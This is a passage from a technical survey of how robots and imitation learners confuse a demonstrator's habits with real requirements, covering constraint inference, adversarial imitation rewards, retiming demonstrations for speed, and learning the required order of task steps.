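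A single recorded trip down the right corridor would prevent this, because Scobee and Sastry's method never adopts a constraint that a demonstration violates. This makes it easier to correct than the 2018 specification learner, which could treat two exceptions in 20 as mistakes. But one careless violation in the recordings is also enough to keep the method from learning a real constraint.

### A game between a policy and a constraint

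Checking candidate bans one by one is practical only when there are few of them. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, replaced the list with a game, so that a neural network can represent the constraint. The constraint $c$ sets a charge for each state and action. One player chooses a policy $\pi$ and the other chooses $c$:

$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda > 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c)$$

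Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $r$ is the known reward, $\lambda$ is the weight on the charge, and $J(\pi, f)$ is the average total of $f$ when an agent follows $\pi$. Two players take turns. The policy player looks for the policy that earns the most reward without running up more charges than the expert would. The constraint player then sets the charges to fall as heavily as possible on all the policies so far and as lightly as possible on the expert.

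Kim and colleagues prove that if the true constraint is among the candidates, enough rounds will produce a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly any more than the expert does. The theorem covers the task in the demonstrations, but it doesn't guarantee that the learned constraint is right about places the expert had no reason to visit.

The problem comes from entropy regularisation, a common training technique that adds a bonus for randomness to keep a policy from settling too early on one way of acting. A policy trained this way has some chance of entering every state it can reach. The constraint player can then penalise any state the expert never visited. The policy sometimes incurs that penalty and the expert never does, so the constraint player always gains by adding it, and its best move is to penalise every such state.

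In the corridor example, the randomised policy goes right half the time. If each trip through the right corridor carries a penalty of one, the policy's average penalty is 0.5 and the porter's is zero. The same penalty on the left corridor would penalise the porter more than the policy. The constraint player therefore forbids the right corridor, although nothing is wrong with it.

### More tasks, and how many are enough

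To remedy this, Kim and colleagues collect demonstrations of several tasks in the same surroundings, with different rewards but the same constraint. If the porter also fetches linen from a cupboard halfway down the right corridor, a ban on that corridor would penalise the porter too. Their algorithm considers only constraints that the expert satisfies in every task, and uses the pooled data to choose among them.

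Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for identifying the constraint exactly, which requires as many distinct expert policies as there are pairs of a state and an action. No policy may be a mixture of the others, each must be optimal for its task, and each task must be one where the expert would earn more without the constraint. Scobee and Sastry's grid, with 81 squares and eight moves, would require 648 such policies. Kim and colleagues call this condition strong and also prove a more practical result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed source. The number of tasks needed to do well on average in new ones grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the square of the length of a task.

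They tested the remedy on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten tasks, each with its own start and goal. The robot could pass through the walls but was penalised for doing so, and the learner had to infer where the walls were. A network trained on one task learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training a separate network for each task and then taking the average or the highest of their outputs did not work either. A network trained on all ten tasks together approximately recovered the walls, and the resulting policies matched the experts in reward and safety.

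The experts in this maze were programs that Kim and colleagues had trained with the true walls in place. They left parts of the maze unvisited because their tasks did not take them there, not because they preferred one side. Pooling tasks should remove habits specific to one task, but not habits that an expert shows in every task. If a porter keeps to the left side of every corridor on every errand, the right half of the floor goes unvisited, and ten errands would support a ban on walking there even more strongly than one.

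### The limits of the demonstrator's vehicle

The result about the driver in the forest comes from an analysis of this same game. Qadri and colleagues also start with a randomised policy that visits every state. The classifier that best separates its states from the expert's gives each state $s$ the score

$$\hat{c}(s) = \ln\frac{\rho_\pi(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are how often the policy and the expert visit $s$. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. The proof assumes that the expert is randomised too and visits every state from which the car can still avoid a tree. That is why the learner forbids the trees and the states where a crash has become inevitable, and nothing else. A real driver with a favourite track through the forest leaves many safe places unvisited, and by the same formula they also get an infinite score.

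A learner can't separate the trees from the doomed states around them by watching more good driving, since any good driver of that car avoids both. In simulations, Qadri and colleagues trained the learner on about 200 combinations of start and goal, once with a nimble car and once with a sluggish one that had less than half the control over speed and steering. The learned regions resembled the separately computed sets of doomed states, and the sluggish car's region was larger. They attribute the errors in these regions to places where demonstrations were sparse.

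The inherited constraint can also make a less agile vehicle too cautious. Suppose a moderately agile car provides the demonstrations and a sluggish one inherits the constraint. The sluggish car has to treat the first car's safety margin around a tree as part of the tree, and add its own margin outside that. By Qadri and colleagues' analysis, a constraint transfers without this excess caution if it comes from a vehicle agile enough to always turn away or stop at the last moment.

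They suggest learning a constraint from each of several vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. The same idea might remove habits that differ between drivers. They leave this method to future work, and it was not among the ways of combining constraints that failed in Kim and colleagues' maze.

### Counting only the alternatives that would have paid better

The inference works best when the expert gave up reward, so a learner could ignore every alternative that would not have earned more. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, do this without recordings of unsafe behaviour. They first train a model of how actions change the state, using only the expert's recordings. They then take short stretches of the demonstrations, alter the actions at random, and use the model to predict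 the outcome. They score each altered stretch by its reward plus an estimate of what an agent could still earn afterwards. If the total exceeds the expert's, they treat the stretch as a violation and train the constraint network to mark it.

They prove that this labelling is correct for a perfect model and a perfectly optimal expert, because the expert would not be optimal if a better option were permitted. If two corridors each take ten steps, a trip down the right one earns no more than the porter's usual trip down the left, so it is not evidence of a ban. Habits that don't reduce the expert's reward are therefore not mistaken for constraints. But if the left corridor takes 12 steps and the porter still uses it out of habit, the ten-step right corridor looks like a forbidden shortcut.

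In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions was 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method, ICSDICE, scored 0.425 even though it also had recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. Zhang and colleagues counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method, so these scores measure whether each method put the region in the right place, not whether it would forbid too much. A planning test is a better check for excessive restrictions. In one maze, a planner using the new constraint reached the goal from 17.7 of 20 starting points on average, against 18.3 with ICSDICE. In another, it reached the goal from 18.7, against 17.3, and violations fell in both mazes. On five simulated robots, average violations were 34.6% to 96.8% lower than with ICSDICE. The average reward rose on two of the robots, while on the others some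 of the safety gain reduced the reward.

Real experts are rarely optimal. Peng and Billard (2024) allow for this with a margin in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*. If the margin is 10% and rewards are positive, an alternative's reward has to be at least 11% higher than the demonstration's before it counts as evidence of a constraint. The learner then won't mistake a habit for a constraint if the habit lowers the expert's reward only slightly, but it may also miss a real constraint with an equally small effect.

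Even a trajectory that breaks a rule passes through many harmless states, so Peng and Billard must also decide which states to treat as forbidden. They pick the ones farthest from anything in the demonstrations. The user sets the minimum distance, and they note that at a distance of zero, nearly every unvisited state counts as forbidden. The method suits an obstacle that the expert keeps well away from, but it works badly when the expert's route is only a habit, because the more an alternative route differs from the expert's, the more readily the learner forbids it.

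### When forbidding the unfamiliar is right

Sometimes a robot's owner wants to ban everything unfamiliar. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes the best case for such a ban. Its method assumes that all the demonstrators stayed within the same safety limits, but doesn't require knowing what any of them was trying to achieve. It represents each demonstrated policy as a point whose coordinates are the average totals of features such as speed and crashes. It then permits only policies whose points lie in the smallest convex shape that contains all the demonstrated ones. Because the limits are linear in the features, any mixture of safe policies is also safe.

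This shape is the largest that guarantees safety. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside it, some set of rewards and limits would make every demonstration optimal and that policy unsafe. A learner that permits policies outside the shape must rely on an extra assumption about what the demonstrators wanted or what form the limits take. For example, if every recorded trip goes left, the data are consistent with the right corridor being dangerous.

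The guarantee limits performance when there are few demonstrations. In a simulated road junction, the method needed about 200 before its policies earned high rewards. When the permitted set was small, the program sometimes found no policy inside it and fell back on a default that stands still before the junction and earns no reward. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour cannot meaningfully generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The junction test partly answers this objection, because a learner that saw only left and right turns could also drive straight on safely and well once it had seen enough of them. Variety among the drivers also helps, because each additional style enlarges the permitted set, but a habit they all share stays compulsory.

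Whether caution is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Suppose the left corridor now takes 16 steps, the right corridor takes 10, and there is a 1% chance that the right corridor really is off limits. Using the right corridor saves six steps, so the risk is worth taking if a violation would do less harm than 600 wasted steps. Wet paint on the floor would probably meet that condition, but an open lift shaft would not. Building a learner that treats both hazards the same is a safety decision that someone should make deliberately.

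### Rewards for being mistaken for the expert

*Adversarial imitation learning* also penalises what the expert didn't do, but through the reward, which here the learner isn't given beforehand. It trains a classifier called a *discriminator* to distinguish the expert's states, often paired with actions, from the agent's. For each state, the discriminator outputs $D$, the estimated probability that it came from the expert. The agent gets more reward when $D$ is higher, so it learns to raise $D$, while the discriminator trains on the agent's latest attempts.

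A perfect discriminator gives $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$. Two common rewards are GAIL's $-\ln(1-D)$ and AIRL's $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$. With this $D$, the AIRL reward equals $\ln(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. This is Qadri and colleagues' constraint score with the sign reversed, so anything that receives an infinite penalty in the constraint game receives an infinitely negative reward here.

An agent might already deliver the trays perfectly but use both corridors equally. In the left corridor, $D$ is 2/3, which gives a GAIL reward of 1.10 per step and an AIRL reward of 0.69. In the right corridor, $D$ is zero, so GAIL gives zero reward and AIRL gives an unlimited penalty. Both rewards therefore train a competent agent to stop using a good route.

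This difference may matter more with human experts. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. AIRL's reward worked best when the demonstrations came from trained software agents, and GAIL's worked best when they came from people. The researchers suspect that GAIL's finite penalty is an advantage when an agent cannot match a person exactly. People pause to think, for instance. These demonstrators also decided when they had finished, while every attempt by the agent lasted 200 steps.

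Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller discriminators, slower discriminator training and more regularisation (measures that keep a network from fitting its data too closely). Orsini and colleagues conclude that a discriminator overfits more easily to the idiosyncrasies of people than to those of trained software. Leaving out the expert's actions also helped with human data, perhaps because the agent had to make similar movements at a different speed. They had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and they caution against general conclusions. Still, their results are a reason to doubt tests that use only software experts, including such tests in the constraint-learning papers above.

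Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explained why the pressure to copy the expert's incidental habits grows as the agent improves. At first the agent does the task badly, so the discriminator can identify the expert by its success. As the agent learns the task, success no longer separates the two, and the discriminator has to rely on whatever differences remain. The reward then depends less and less on doing the task.

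The TRAIL method uses two countermeasures. It cuts off the agent's attempts soon after they start to look successful, so that success stays rare in the agent's data and still distinguishes the expert. It also collects the first ten frames of each recording and trains the discriminator so that it cannot distinguish the expert's opening frames from the agent's, because neither has done much yet and any difference must be irrelevant to the task. In a simulated block-lifting task with two irrelevant blocks on the table, TRAIL scored about 180 out of 200, while a version with only the early cut-off scored about 30.

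TRAIL's opening frames show the scene before the work begins, so they can reveal an irrelevant block but not an irrelevant route, such as the porter's preferred left corridor. Żołna and colleagues also tried recordings of random movement in place of opening frames, and these lack the porter's habits too. Someone who wanted the discriminator to ignore a habit this way would have to supply examples that differ only in that habit, and so would already have to know about it.

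Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to avoid naming the irrelevant features by penalising the discriminator for relying on features whose connection with the expert changes from one setting to another. In one of their tests, the habit is the route an expert takes to a target on a plane. The ten expert trajectories each pass through an intermediate point that differs between experts, but only the distance to the target counts in the score.

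The paper reports a consistent benefit in this test, but its results do not show one. The test combined four penalty strengths with two imitation methods and four training schedules. Only 16 of the 32 results with the penalty are better than the matching result without it, which is what one would expect if the penalty made no difference. The penalty helped more in simulated locomotion. On a four-legged robot, for example, it raised GAIL's average score from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304. That test was not designed to separate habits from the task, so the gain may come from steadier training. Even if the penalty works as intended, it can only remove habits that vary between settings. If all ten experts had made the same detour, the detour would have looked as stable as the target.

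## Robots that inherit the operator's speed

Robots that learn by copying people usually copy their speed as well. A person typically gives demonstrations by steering the robot by remote control (teleoperation) while the system records camera images and the arm's position at fixed intervals. As Arachchige, Chen and colleagues explain in *SAIL* (2025), the policy then learns to predict the next several positions, one for each interval. If the operator moved the arm 1 cm in a twentieth of a second, the policy learns to move it 1 cm in that step, and if the operator paused to think, the policy learns to hold the arm still.

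Operators are often slow for reasons that have little to do with the task. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that even people with over 100 hours of practice struggle to steer a robot arm as fluently as they move their own hands. They can't see the whole scene, they feel nothing through the controls, and the equipment adds a delay. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) found that operators in a standard set of simulated tasks used between a third and two thirds of the movement that the controller allows per step. They were also about as slow far from the object as close to it, which suggests awkward controls or general caution rather than care in handling the object.

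So far the robot is only copying the demonstrator's speed, because nothing in the policy marks a faster movement as wrong. Speed becomes a requirement when someone scores the timing, such as by comparing the robot's position with the demonstrator's at every moment. Suppose a demonstrator moves a cup 40 cm in a straight line to a saucer, at a steady speed, in four seconds. A robot that follows the same line in two seconds and then waits is 10 cm away from the demonstrator on average. A robot that keeps the demonstrator's pace but runs 5 cm to one side of the line is 5 cm away throughout, so it scores better even if it misses the saucer.

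### Hurrying where operators vary

DemoSpeedup shortens the recordings before training. Guo and colleagues reasoned that operators can move a robot through open space in many acceptable ways but act much more alike when they pick something up or line up two parts. The spread of their actions should therefore show where precision matters.

A recording contains only one action for each moment, so Guo and colleagues estimate the spread of possible actions by first training an ordinary policy on the recordings at their original speed. For each frame, they draw many actions from this policy and compute their entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread. A clustering program marks stretches with low entropy as precise and the rest as casual. The method then deletes some actions, more in the casual stretches, and trains a new policy on the remainder. Where every fourth action remains, the new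 policy does in one step what the operator did in four. The method also makes several copies of each stretch with different starting points, so that every camera image stays in the training data. Without these copies, average success on two test tasks fell from 56% to 29% for one type of policy.

Across 11 simulated tasks, policies of that type succeeded 70% of the time at the original speed and 74% of the time with DemoSpeedup. In the best case, they finished in a third of the steps. Simply playing every second action of the original policy lowered success to 62%. (These averages come from the results for each task. The paper prints higher ones, apparently because it divides the totals by ten.)

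On a real two-armed robot, the faster policy sorted yoghurt bottles in 20 seconds, compared with 57 for the original policy, and succeeded in 31 of 40 trials rather than 29. In another task, scanning bags on a conveyor belt, the operator's pace had been good enough at the belt's original speed. When the researchers doubled that speed, the original policy succeeded in 2 of 30 trials and the faster one in 16.

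Treating low entropy as a sign of precision follows the old rule that whatever stays constant must matter, and it has the same weakness. An operator who always hesitates just above the cup will produce consistent actions there, so the hesitation can be mistaken for precision. Conversely, a full glass of water can be carried along many good routes, and that variety can wrongly suggest that the robot may speed up, although every route has to be slow. The method also leaves the user to set the overall rate, because slower operators leave more room for acceleration.

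### Playing the same actions faster

SAIL leaves the recorded timing alone during training and changes the speed when the robot acts. If the recordings have an interval of $\delta^*$ between positions, the robot uses

$$\delta_t = \max(c_t\,\delta^*,\ \delta_{\min}),$$

where $c_t$ is at most 1. A value of 0.2 plays the actions five times as fast. The program switches between two preset values of $c_t$, a slow one for critical actions and a fast one for everything else. It has two ways to recognise a critical action. One is to group the demonstrated positions by how complicated the motion is and train the policy to predict when it is in a complicated stretch. The other is to check whether the gripper is about to open or close.

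Computing time determines the minimum duration of each action, $\delta_{\min}$, because the robot must not run out of actions before the next batch arrives. If a batch takes 0.2 seconds to arrive and contains eight usable actions, each action must last at least 25 milliseconds.

Playing actions faster also makes a soft controller fall further behind its targets, which puts the robot in situations that the training data do not cover. Arachchige and colleagues therefore train the policy on the positions the arm reached, not the ones the operator commanded, and use a stiffer controller to follow them.

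In simulation, SAIL lifted a block almost four times as fast as the demonstrators and succeeded every time. It fitted a square nut onto a peg only 1.18 times as fast, succeeding in 86% of trials, compared with 83% at the original speed. On two real robots, its largest speedup was in wiping a board, which it did 3.26 times as fast as the demonstrators. It succeeded in 7 of 10 wiping trials, while a simpler accelerated policy was slower but succeeded in 9. The researchers suspect that the stiff controller performed poorly under constant contact. They did not run the original policy at normal speed on the real robots, so we can't tell from these trials how much the extra speed reduced the success rate.

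### Giving the path a new clock

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, separate where the robot goes from when it gets there. They measure progress by arc length, the distance covered along the path, and count rotation and gripper movement as distance too. Between two recorded frames, progress is

$$\Delta s = \sqrt{\|\Delta p\|^2 + (0.3\,\theta)^2 + (0.15\,\Delta o)^2}$$

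in metres, where $\Delta p$ is the change in position, $\theta$ the rotation in radians, and $\Delta o$ the change in how far the gripper is open, from 0 to 1. Arc length doesn't grow during a pause. A recording then consists of a path and a clock $t(s)$ that gives the time at which the robot reached each point $s$. To retime the recording, one keeps the path and computes a new clock from a predicted speed $\hat v$:

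$$\hat t(s) = \int_0^s \frac{ds'}{\hat v(s')}$$

The prediction comes from the *speed prior*, a neural network that learns how fast people move along different paths. Its inputs are a 32 cm window of the path, images from a wrist camera and the task instruction. For every 2 cm, it predicts a distribution of speeds, because people move along the same stretch at different speeds. The user then picks a quantile, such as the median, which half of the demonstrators would not exceed, or the 0.9 quantile, which 90% would not exceed. In the following invented example, the predicted medians are 200 mm/s in open air and 50 mm/s near the grasp, and the 0.9 quantiles are twice as high.

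| Stretch of the path | Recorded time | Time at the median | Time at the 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm through open air | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s |
| 10 cm through open air, with a pause of 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.25 s |
| Last 2 cm before the grasp | 0.5 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| Total | 4.0 s | 1.4 s | 0.7 s |

Moon and colleagues trained the prior on two large collections of demonstrations, one from teleoperated robots and one from people moving a gripper by hand. The network also receives a label for the type of demonstration. To retime a teleoperated recording, they estimate how fast someone with a handheld gripper would have followed the same path.

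The retimed motion still slows down where the faster demonstrators did. At 2 to 4 cm from a grasp or release, teleoperators moved at 45% of their open-air speed, and people with a handheld gripper moved at 67% of theirs. Retiming therefore speeds up the arm by a factor of 1.57 there, compared with 1.28 in open air. Some of the operators' caution around grasps evidently came from the remote control rather than the task.

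A human pace can be too fast for a robot arm, so Moon and colleagues also built a controller that uses the predicted pace as an upper limit. It slows the arm only where the arm would otherwise exceed a limit on speed, acceleration or torque. In a test that kept the recorded timing and changed only the controller, a policy folded a towel in 4 of 30 trials with a common type of controller and in 29 of 30 with the new one.

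The main test on a real robot was stacking three cups. The team recorded 412 handheld demonstrations and retimed them all to the pace of the shortest quarter. The policy with the original timing took 6.02 seconds, and the retimed policy, with the 0.95 quantile, took 3.50 seconds. Each succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Both ran under the new controller, so the controller doesn't explain the difference in speed. On 120 simulated tasks, retiming raised success from 46% to 58% at twice the original speed, while speeding everything up equally gave 53% at nearly the same speed. These tasks have time limits, so a slow policy can fail by running out of time.

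### Why it was not enough to pick fast demonstrations

Moon and colleagues tried the simpler method of discarding the slow cup recordings and training only on the fast ones. The policy trained on the shortest quarter of the recordings succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials, and its successful attempts took 7.14 seconds, longer than those of the policy trained on everything. The likely reason is too little data, since that quarter held 98 recordings and 16% of the frames. Retiming gives the policy the pace of those 98 recordings and keeps the paths and cup positions in the other 314.

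A shortage of data is a less convincing explanation for the result from the teleoperated collection. The researchers selected 16,609 of its 74,546 recordings, whose pace was 1.5 times that of the whole collection. The resulting policy ran only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on all the recordings and succeeded no more often. The paper doesn't isolate the cause. Many of the fast recordings may have shown easy tasks or uncluttered scenes, so that the policy learned to be quick only in similar situations. Selecting whole recordings is also a crude way to select for speed, because only 18% of the variation in speed (on a logarithmic scale) was between recordings, and the rest was between moments of the same recording.

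### When the task sets the pace

Speed is sometimes part of the task. In SAIL's simulations, the arm sometimes threw a can out of the workspace by moving it too fast. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) uses two tasks that call for different speeds. One is straightening a rope, which people do by swinging it quickly. The other is carrying a base stacked with two loose blocks, which may fall over if the robot hurries.

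They filmed people doing both tasks by hand, divided each performance into four phases such as "approach" and "grasp", and compared the length of each phase with its length in the robot recordings. They used the ratios to set how much to speed up each phase. After this change, the rope recordings ran up to about six times as fast, and the block recordings ran about twice as fast at first and 1.2 times as fast later.

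| Training data | Rope: successes and time | Blocks: successes and time |
|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 12 of 20, 14.8 s | 11 of 20, 14.5 s |
| Everything twice as fast | 13 of 20, 8.5 s | 9 of 20, 8.0 s |
| Everything four times as fast | 11 of 20, 5.9 s | 5 of 20, 4.9 s |
| DemoSpeedup | 10 of 20, 6.0 s | 6 of 20, 5.3 s |
| Speed from human timing | 16 of 20, 5.6 s | 17 of 20, 12.9 s |

Human timing correctly indicated that the rope allowed much more acceleration than the blocks. But the experiment does not show that a robot should move at human speed. The method compares numbers of frames, and the human recordings had about 20 frames per second while the robot recordings had about 10. A ratio of 1.2 therefore means that the person was about 2.4 times as fast as the robot, and the method's target was mostly half of human speed. At full human speed, the later block phases would have run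 faster than in the test with a uniform twofold speedup, which succeeded only 9 times.

Arc length causes a different difficulty when waiting is part of the task. Someone who pours water may hold the jug still for two seconds while the glass fills. Arc length doesn't grow during that time, so the pause has zero duration on the new clock. If the faster demonstrators waited too, the predicted speed for that stretch will be low, but the robot will creep through the surrounding 2 cm instead of holding still. Moon and colleagues also note that their method cannot exceed the fastest speeds demonstrated. If every demonstrator is needlessly slow at the same point, the retimed robot will be slow there too.

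### Looking at the scene

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *PaceVLA* that the need for precision depends on what the robot is interacting with, whereas DemoSpeedup and SAIL both infer it from statistics of the actions. Their policy can issue fine or coarse actions, and a small network chooses between them using the camera images and the instruction. The network learns from labels that a large vision-language model assigns, using criteria based partly on trial runs at fixed speeds. The policy ran up to 1.8 times as fast as the original while maintaining its success rates.

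*RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the speed for each short window of a recording. The model receives a description of the scene, measurements of the motion, and a comparison of what each speed would save and what detail it would lose. It starts at 2x speed and drops to 1.5x or 1x if the lost detail seems to matter. On 40 simulated tasks, successful attempts took 36% fewer steps, but the success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

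Lee and colleagues weigh speed against failures by dividing the total number of steps, including those spent on failed attempts, by the number of successes. On this measure, their method was 1.26 times as efficient as the original policy on those 40 tasks, but only 1.015 times as efficient on 24 kitchen tasks. DemoSpeedup scored 0.93 and 0.83, worse than both no acceleration and a uniform twofold speedup. This comparison and the one with the rope and blocks may understate what DemoSpeedup can do, because both come from developers of rival methods who adapted it to their own policies. Still, its original results did not carry over to these settings.

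A policy can also learn several speeds at once. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6*, trained one on recordings at one, two and three times the original speed. In 20 trials of tidying a table, it succeeded 90% of the time at triple speed, while a policy that was trained only at normal speed and skipped actions to go equally fast succeeded 50% of the time. The robot could also generate a plan at each speed and choose one based on the proposed motion, the state of the task and recent progress. This cut completion time from 82 to 48 seconds with a 95% success rate, but the comparison is reported for only one task.

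### What the controller can carry out

Li and colleagues trace many failures of accelerated policies to the robot's controller. Their simulated arm can move at most 5 cm per step in each direction. If an operator moved it 2 cm in each of three steps and a program merges these into one, the new recording contains a 6 cm command, but the arm moves only 5 cm. The policy is then trained on a result that the robot can't produce. Li and colleagues counted these impossible commands in a task of putting a can into a bin, where the policy succeeded 92% of the time at the original speed.

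| Retiming | Commands beyond the limit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Everything 1.5 times as fast | 30% | 87% |
| Everything twice as fast | 60% | 60% |
| Everything three times as fast | 72% | 1% |
| Merge up to two steps, only within the limit | 0% | 96% |

The last row is their own method, which shortened the recordings by a factor of only 1.25. The factor ranged from 1.25 to 1.89 across four tasks, counting versions of the method that could merge up to four steps. The possible gain depends on how much speed the operator left unused. The method changed almost nothing on demonstrations from a program that already used 95% of the allowed movement.

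This rule decides where to stay slow without identifying which parts of the task are delicate. It also gives a reason to doubt DemoSpeedup's choice of stretches. In these recordings, high entropy marked the stretches where operators were already carrying the object quickly, which left little room to speed up. On the square-nut task, merging steps in those stretches gave a 53% success rate, while four other ways of choosing where to merge gave 70% to 76% at similar speeds.

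The limit does not explain every failure. Li and colleagues made four versions of the can recordings with the same overall speed and the same share of impossible commands, but success still differed by up to nine percentage points depending on where those commands fell. When they retrained a larger, pretrained model that works from camera images, it succeeded 87% of the time at the original speed but 71% with retiming that stayed within the limit. All of these tests were in simulation.

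## Telling a required order of steps from a habitual one

Retiming a recording changes how long each step takes but not the order the demonstrator chose. Anyone who does one thing at a time has to choose some order, even for steps that don't depend on each other. Every demonstration therefore shows a stricter order than the task requires, and the learner has to work out which parts of it matter.

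### An order stands until someone breaks it

A *precedence graph* is a diagram of the required order of steps. An arrow from one step to another means that the first must be complete before the second starts, and any order that respects the arrows is allowed. The true graph for the dinner table has arrows from the large plate to the small plate and from the small plate to the bowl. The other five pieces have no arrows.

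In *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments*, Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues (2007) gave household robots a simple rule for learning these graphs, which treats every observed order as a requirement until a demonstration breaks it. After one demonstration, the graph has an arrow for every pair of steps, so the robot can only repeat the sequence it saw. Each new demonstration removes the arrows that it contradicts. If $R_m$ is the set of arrows after $m$ demonstrations, and $R_D$ contains every pair of steps in the order that the next demonstration shows, the update is

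$$R_{m+1} = R_m \cap R_D.$$

They tested the rule on laying a place with a plate, a fork and a cup, which can go down in any order.

| Demonstration | Order shown | Arrows that remain | Orders the robot may use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | plate, fork, cup | all three pairs | 1 |
| 2 | plate, fork, cup | all three pairs | 1 |
| 3 | fork, plate, cup | plate before cup, fork before cup | 2 |
| 4 | cup, fork, plate | none | 6 |

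The robot learned nothing about order from the second demonstration. Someone with a fixed routine could give a hundred demonstrations and still show it only one of the six possible orders. A teacher who understood the rule could have finished in two, by showing one sequence and then its reverse.

Pardowitz and colleagues start from the strictest graph because a household robot may have to act long before it sees a second demonstration. If the demonstrations are correct, the graph will never lose a real requirement that one step come before another. If the robot is too rigid, the user can demonstrate the task again, but may not notice the problem until something interferes with the usual order, such as the plates still being in the dishwasher.

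The rule can also make the graph too loose. One careless demonstration permanently removes a real requirement. Because the graph contains only statements about pairs, it can't express a requirement that involves three steps. Suppose a cook has to rinse the cloth between wiping the meat board and wiping the vegetable board, but can start with either board. Two demonstrations, one starting with each board, remove every arrow. The robot may then wipe both boards and rinse the cloth afterwards.

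### How often chance looks like a rule

Suppose two steps can be done in either order and the demonstrator has no preference. The first demonstration sets an order, and each later one has an even chance of matching it, so $n$ demonstrations all show the same order with probability $2^{1-n}$. If the demonstrator uses one order 90% of the time, that probability is $0.9^n + 0.1^n$.

The fork, knife, spoon, glass and mug can be set out for dinner in any order, so they form ten pairs with no required order. The table shows how many of ten such pairs would, on average, appear to have one.

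| Demonstrations | False requirements, no preference | False requirements, 90% habit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 3.5 |
| 20 | under 0.001 | 1.2 |

If the demonstrator has no preferred order, five demonstrations are enough to bring the average below one. If the demonstrator habitually uses one order 90% of the time, it takes 22, and at 99% it takes 230. A few demonstrations can therefore rule out most coincidences but not most habits.

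Real requirements can also make other orders look required. The bowl has to go down after both plates, so it tends to come late, and the fork precedes it in three-quarters of the acceptable orders. The dinner table has 25 free pairs, counting those that combine a free piece with a plate or the bowl. A demonstrator who picked at random from the 6,720 acceptable orders would still leave an average of 3.3 false requirements after five demonstrations.

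### Weighing whole formulas

The learner that Shah and colleagues built for the dinner table can keep an order that a few demonstrations break, whereas the counterexample rule drops it after one. Their method gives each candidate formula a prior probability and multiplies it by a likelihood, which says how well the formula accounts for the demonstrations. Every candidate follows the same template:

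$$\varphi = \varphi_{\text{global}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{eventual}} \wedge \varphi_{\text{order}}$$

The first part lists conditions that must always hold, such as keeping the wrists away from the centrepiece. The second lists the steps that must eventually happen. The third lists pairs of steps in a required order, each in the form "no bowl until the small plate is in place". An ordering clause has no effect when the meal doesn't need the pieces it mentions. A performance without a spoon therefore satisfies "fork before spoon", so some of the 67 performances that agreed with this rule may not have tested it.

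Shah and colleagues tried three priors for the third part, each of which generates orderings of a different shape.

| Prior | What it generates | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Single chain | All the steps in one fixed sequence | Fork and spoon in either order |
| Sets of chains | Several fixed sequences, with no order between them | Plate first, then fork and spoon in either order |
| Forest | Steps that branch out from earlier steps | Battery and circuit board in either order, but both before the cover |

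The single chain imposes unnecessary order on any task whose steps can be done in more than one order. The forest lets each step branch from only one other, so a learner that uses it for the electronic device in the last row must either put the battery and the board in a fixed order or leave out the rule that puts one of them before the cover. Shah and colleagues tested the second and third priors on the dinner table, whose true rules fit both.

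The method treats all $2^N$ combinations of true and false for a formula's $N$ clauses as equally likely by chance, so each added clause doubles the likelihood of a performance that makes every clause true. This is a rough version of the comparison with a random agent, a comparison that favours the tightest formula. It is accurate for "fork before spoon", which halves the number of possible orders.

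It rewards long chains far too much, because the template lists every pair in a chain, including pairs that follow from the others. Eight pieces in a fixed sequence produce 28 ordering clauses, which multiply the likelihood of each matching performance by about 268 million, but someone placing the pieces at random would produce that sequence once in 40,320 attempts on average.

Shah and colleagues set the penalty for a violation so that one violating performance would cancel four that comply. By that description, the four performances that placed the spoon first cancelled only 16 of the other 67. The learner that added the fork rule used the forest prior. With the sets-of-chains prior, the true specification was among the five most probable formulas for every amount of training data, though not necessarily first.

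In simulated tasks where an agent visited several places, Shah and colleagues found that the forest prior favoured longer chains. When the order didn't matter, it produced more unnecessary orderings than the sets-of-chains prior, although both priors ranked the true formula first after ten demonstrations. When the agent had to visit four places in a fixed sequence, the forest prior recovered more of the correct orderings from few demonstrations, but it still missed some after 30.

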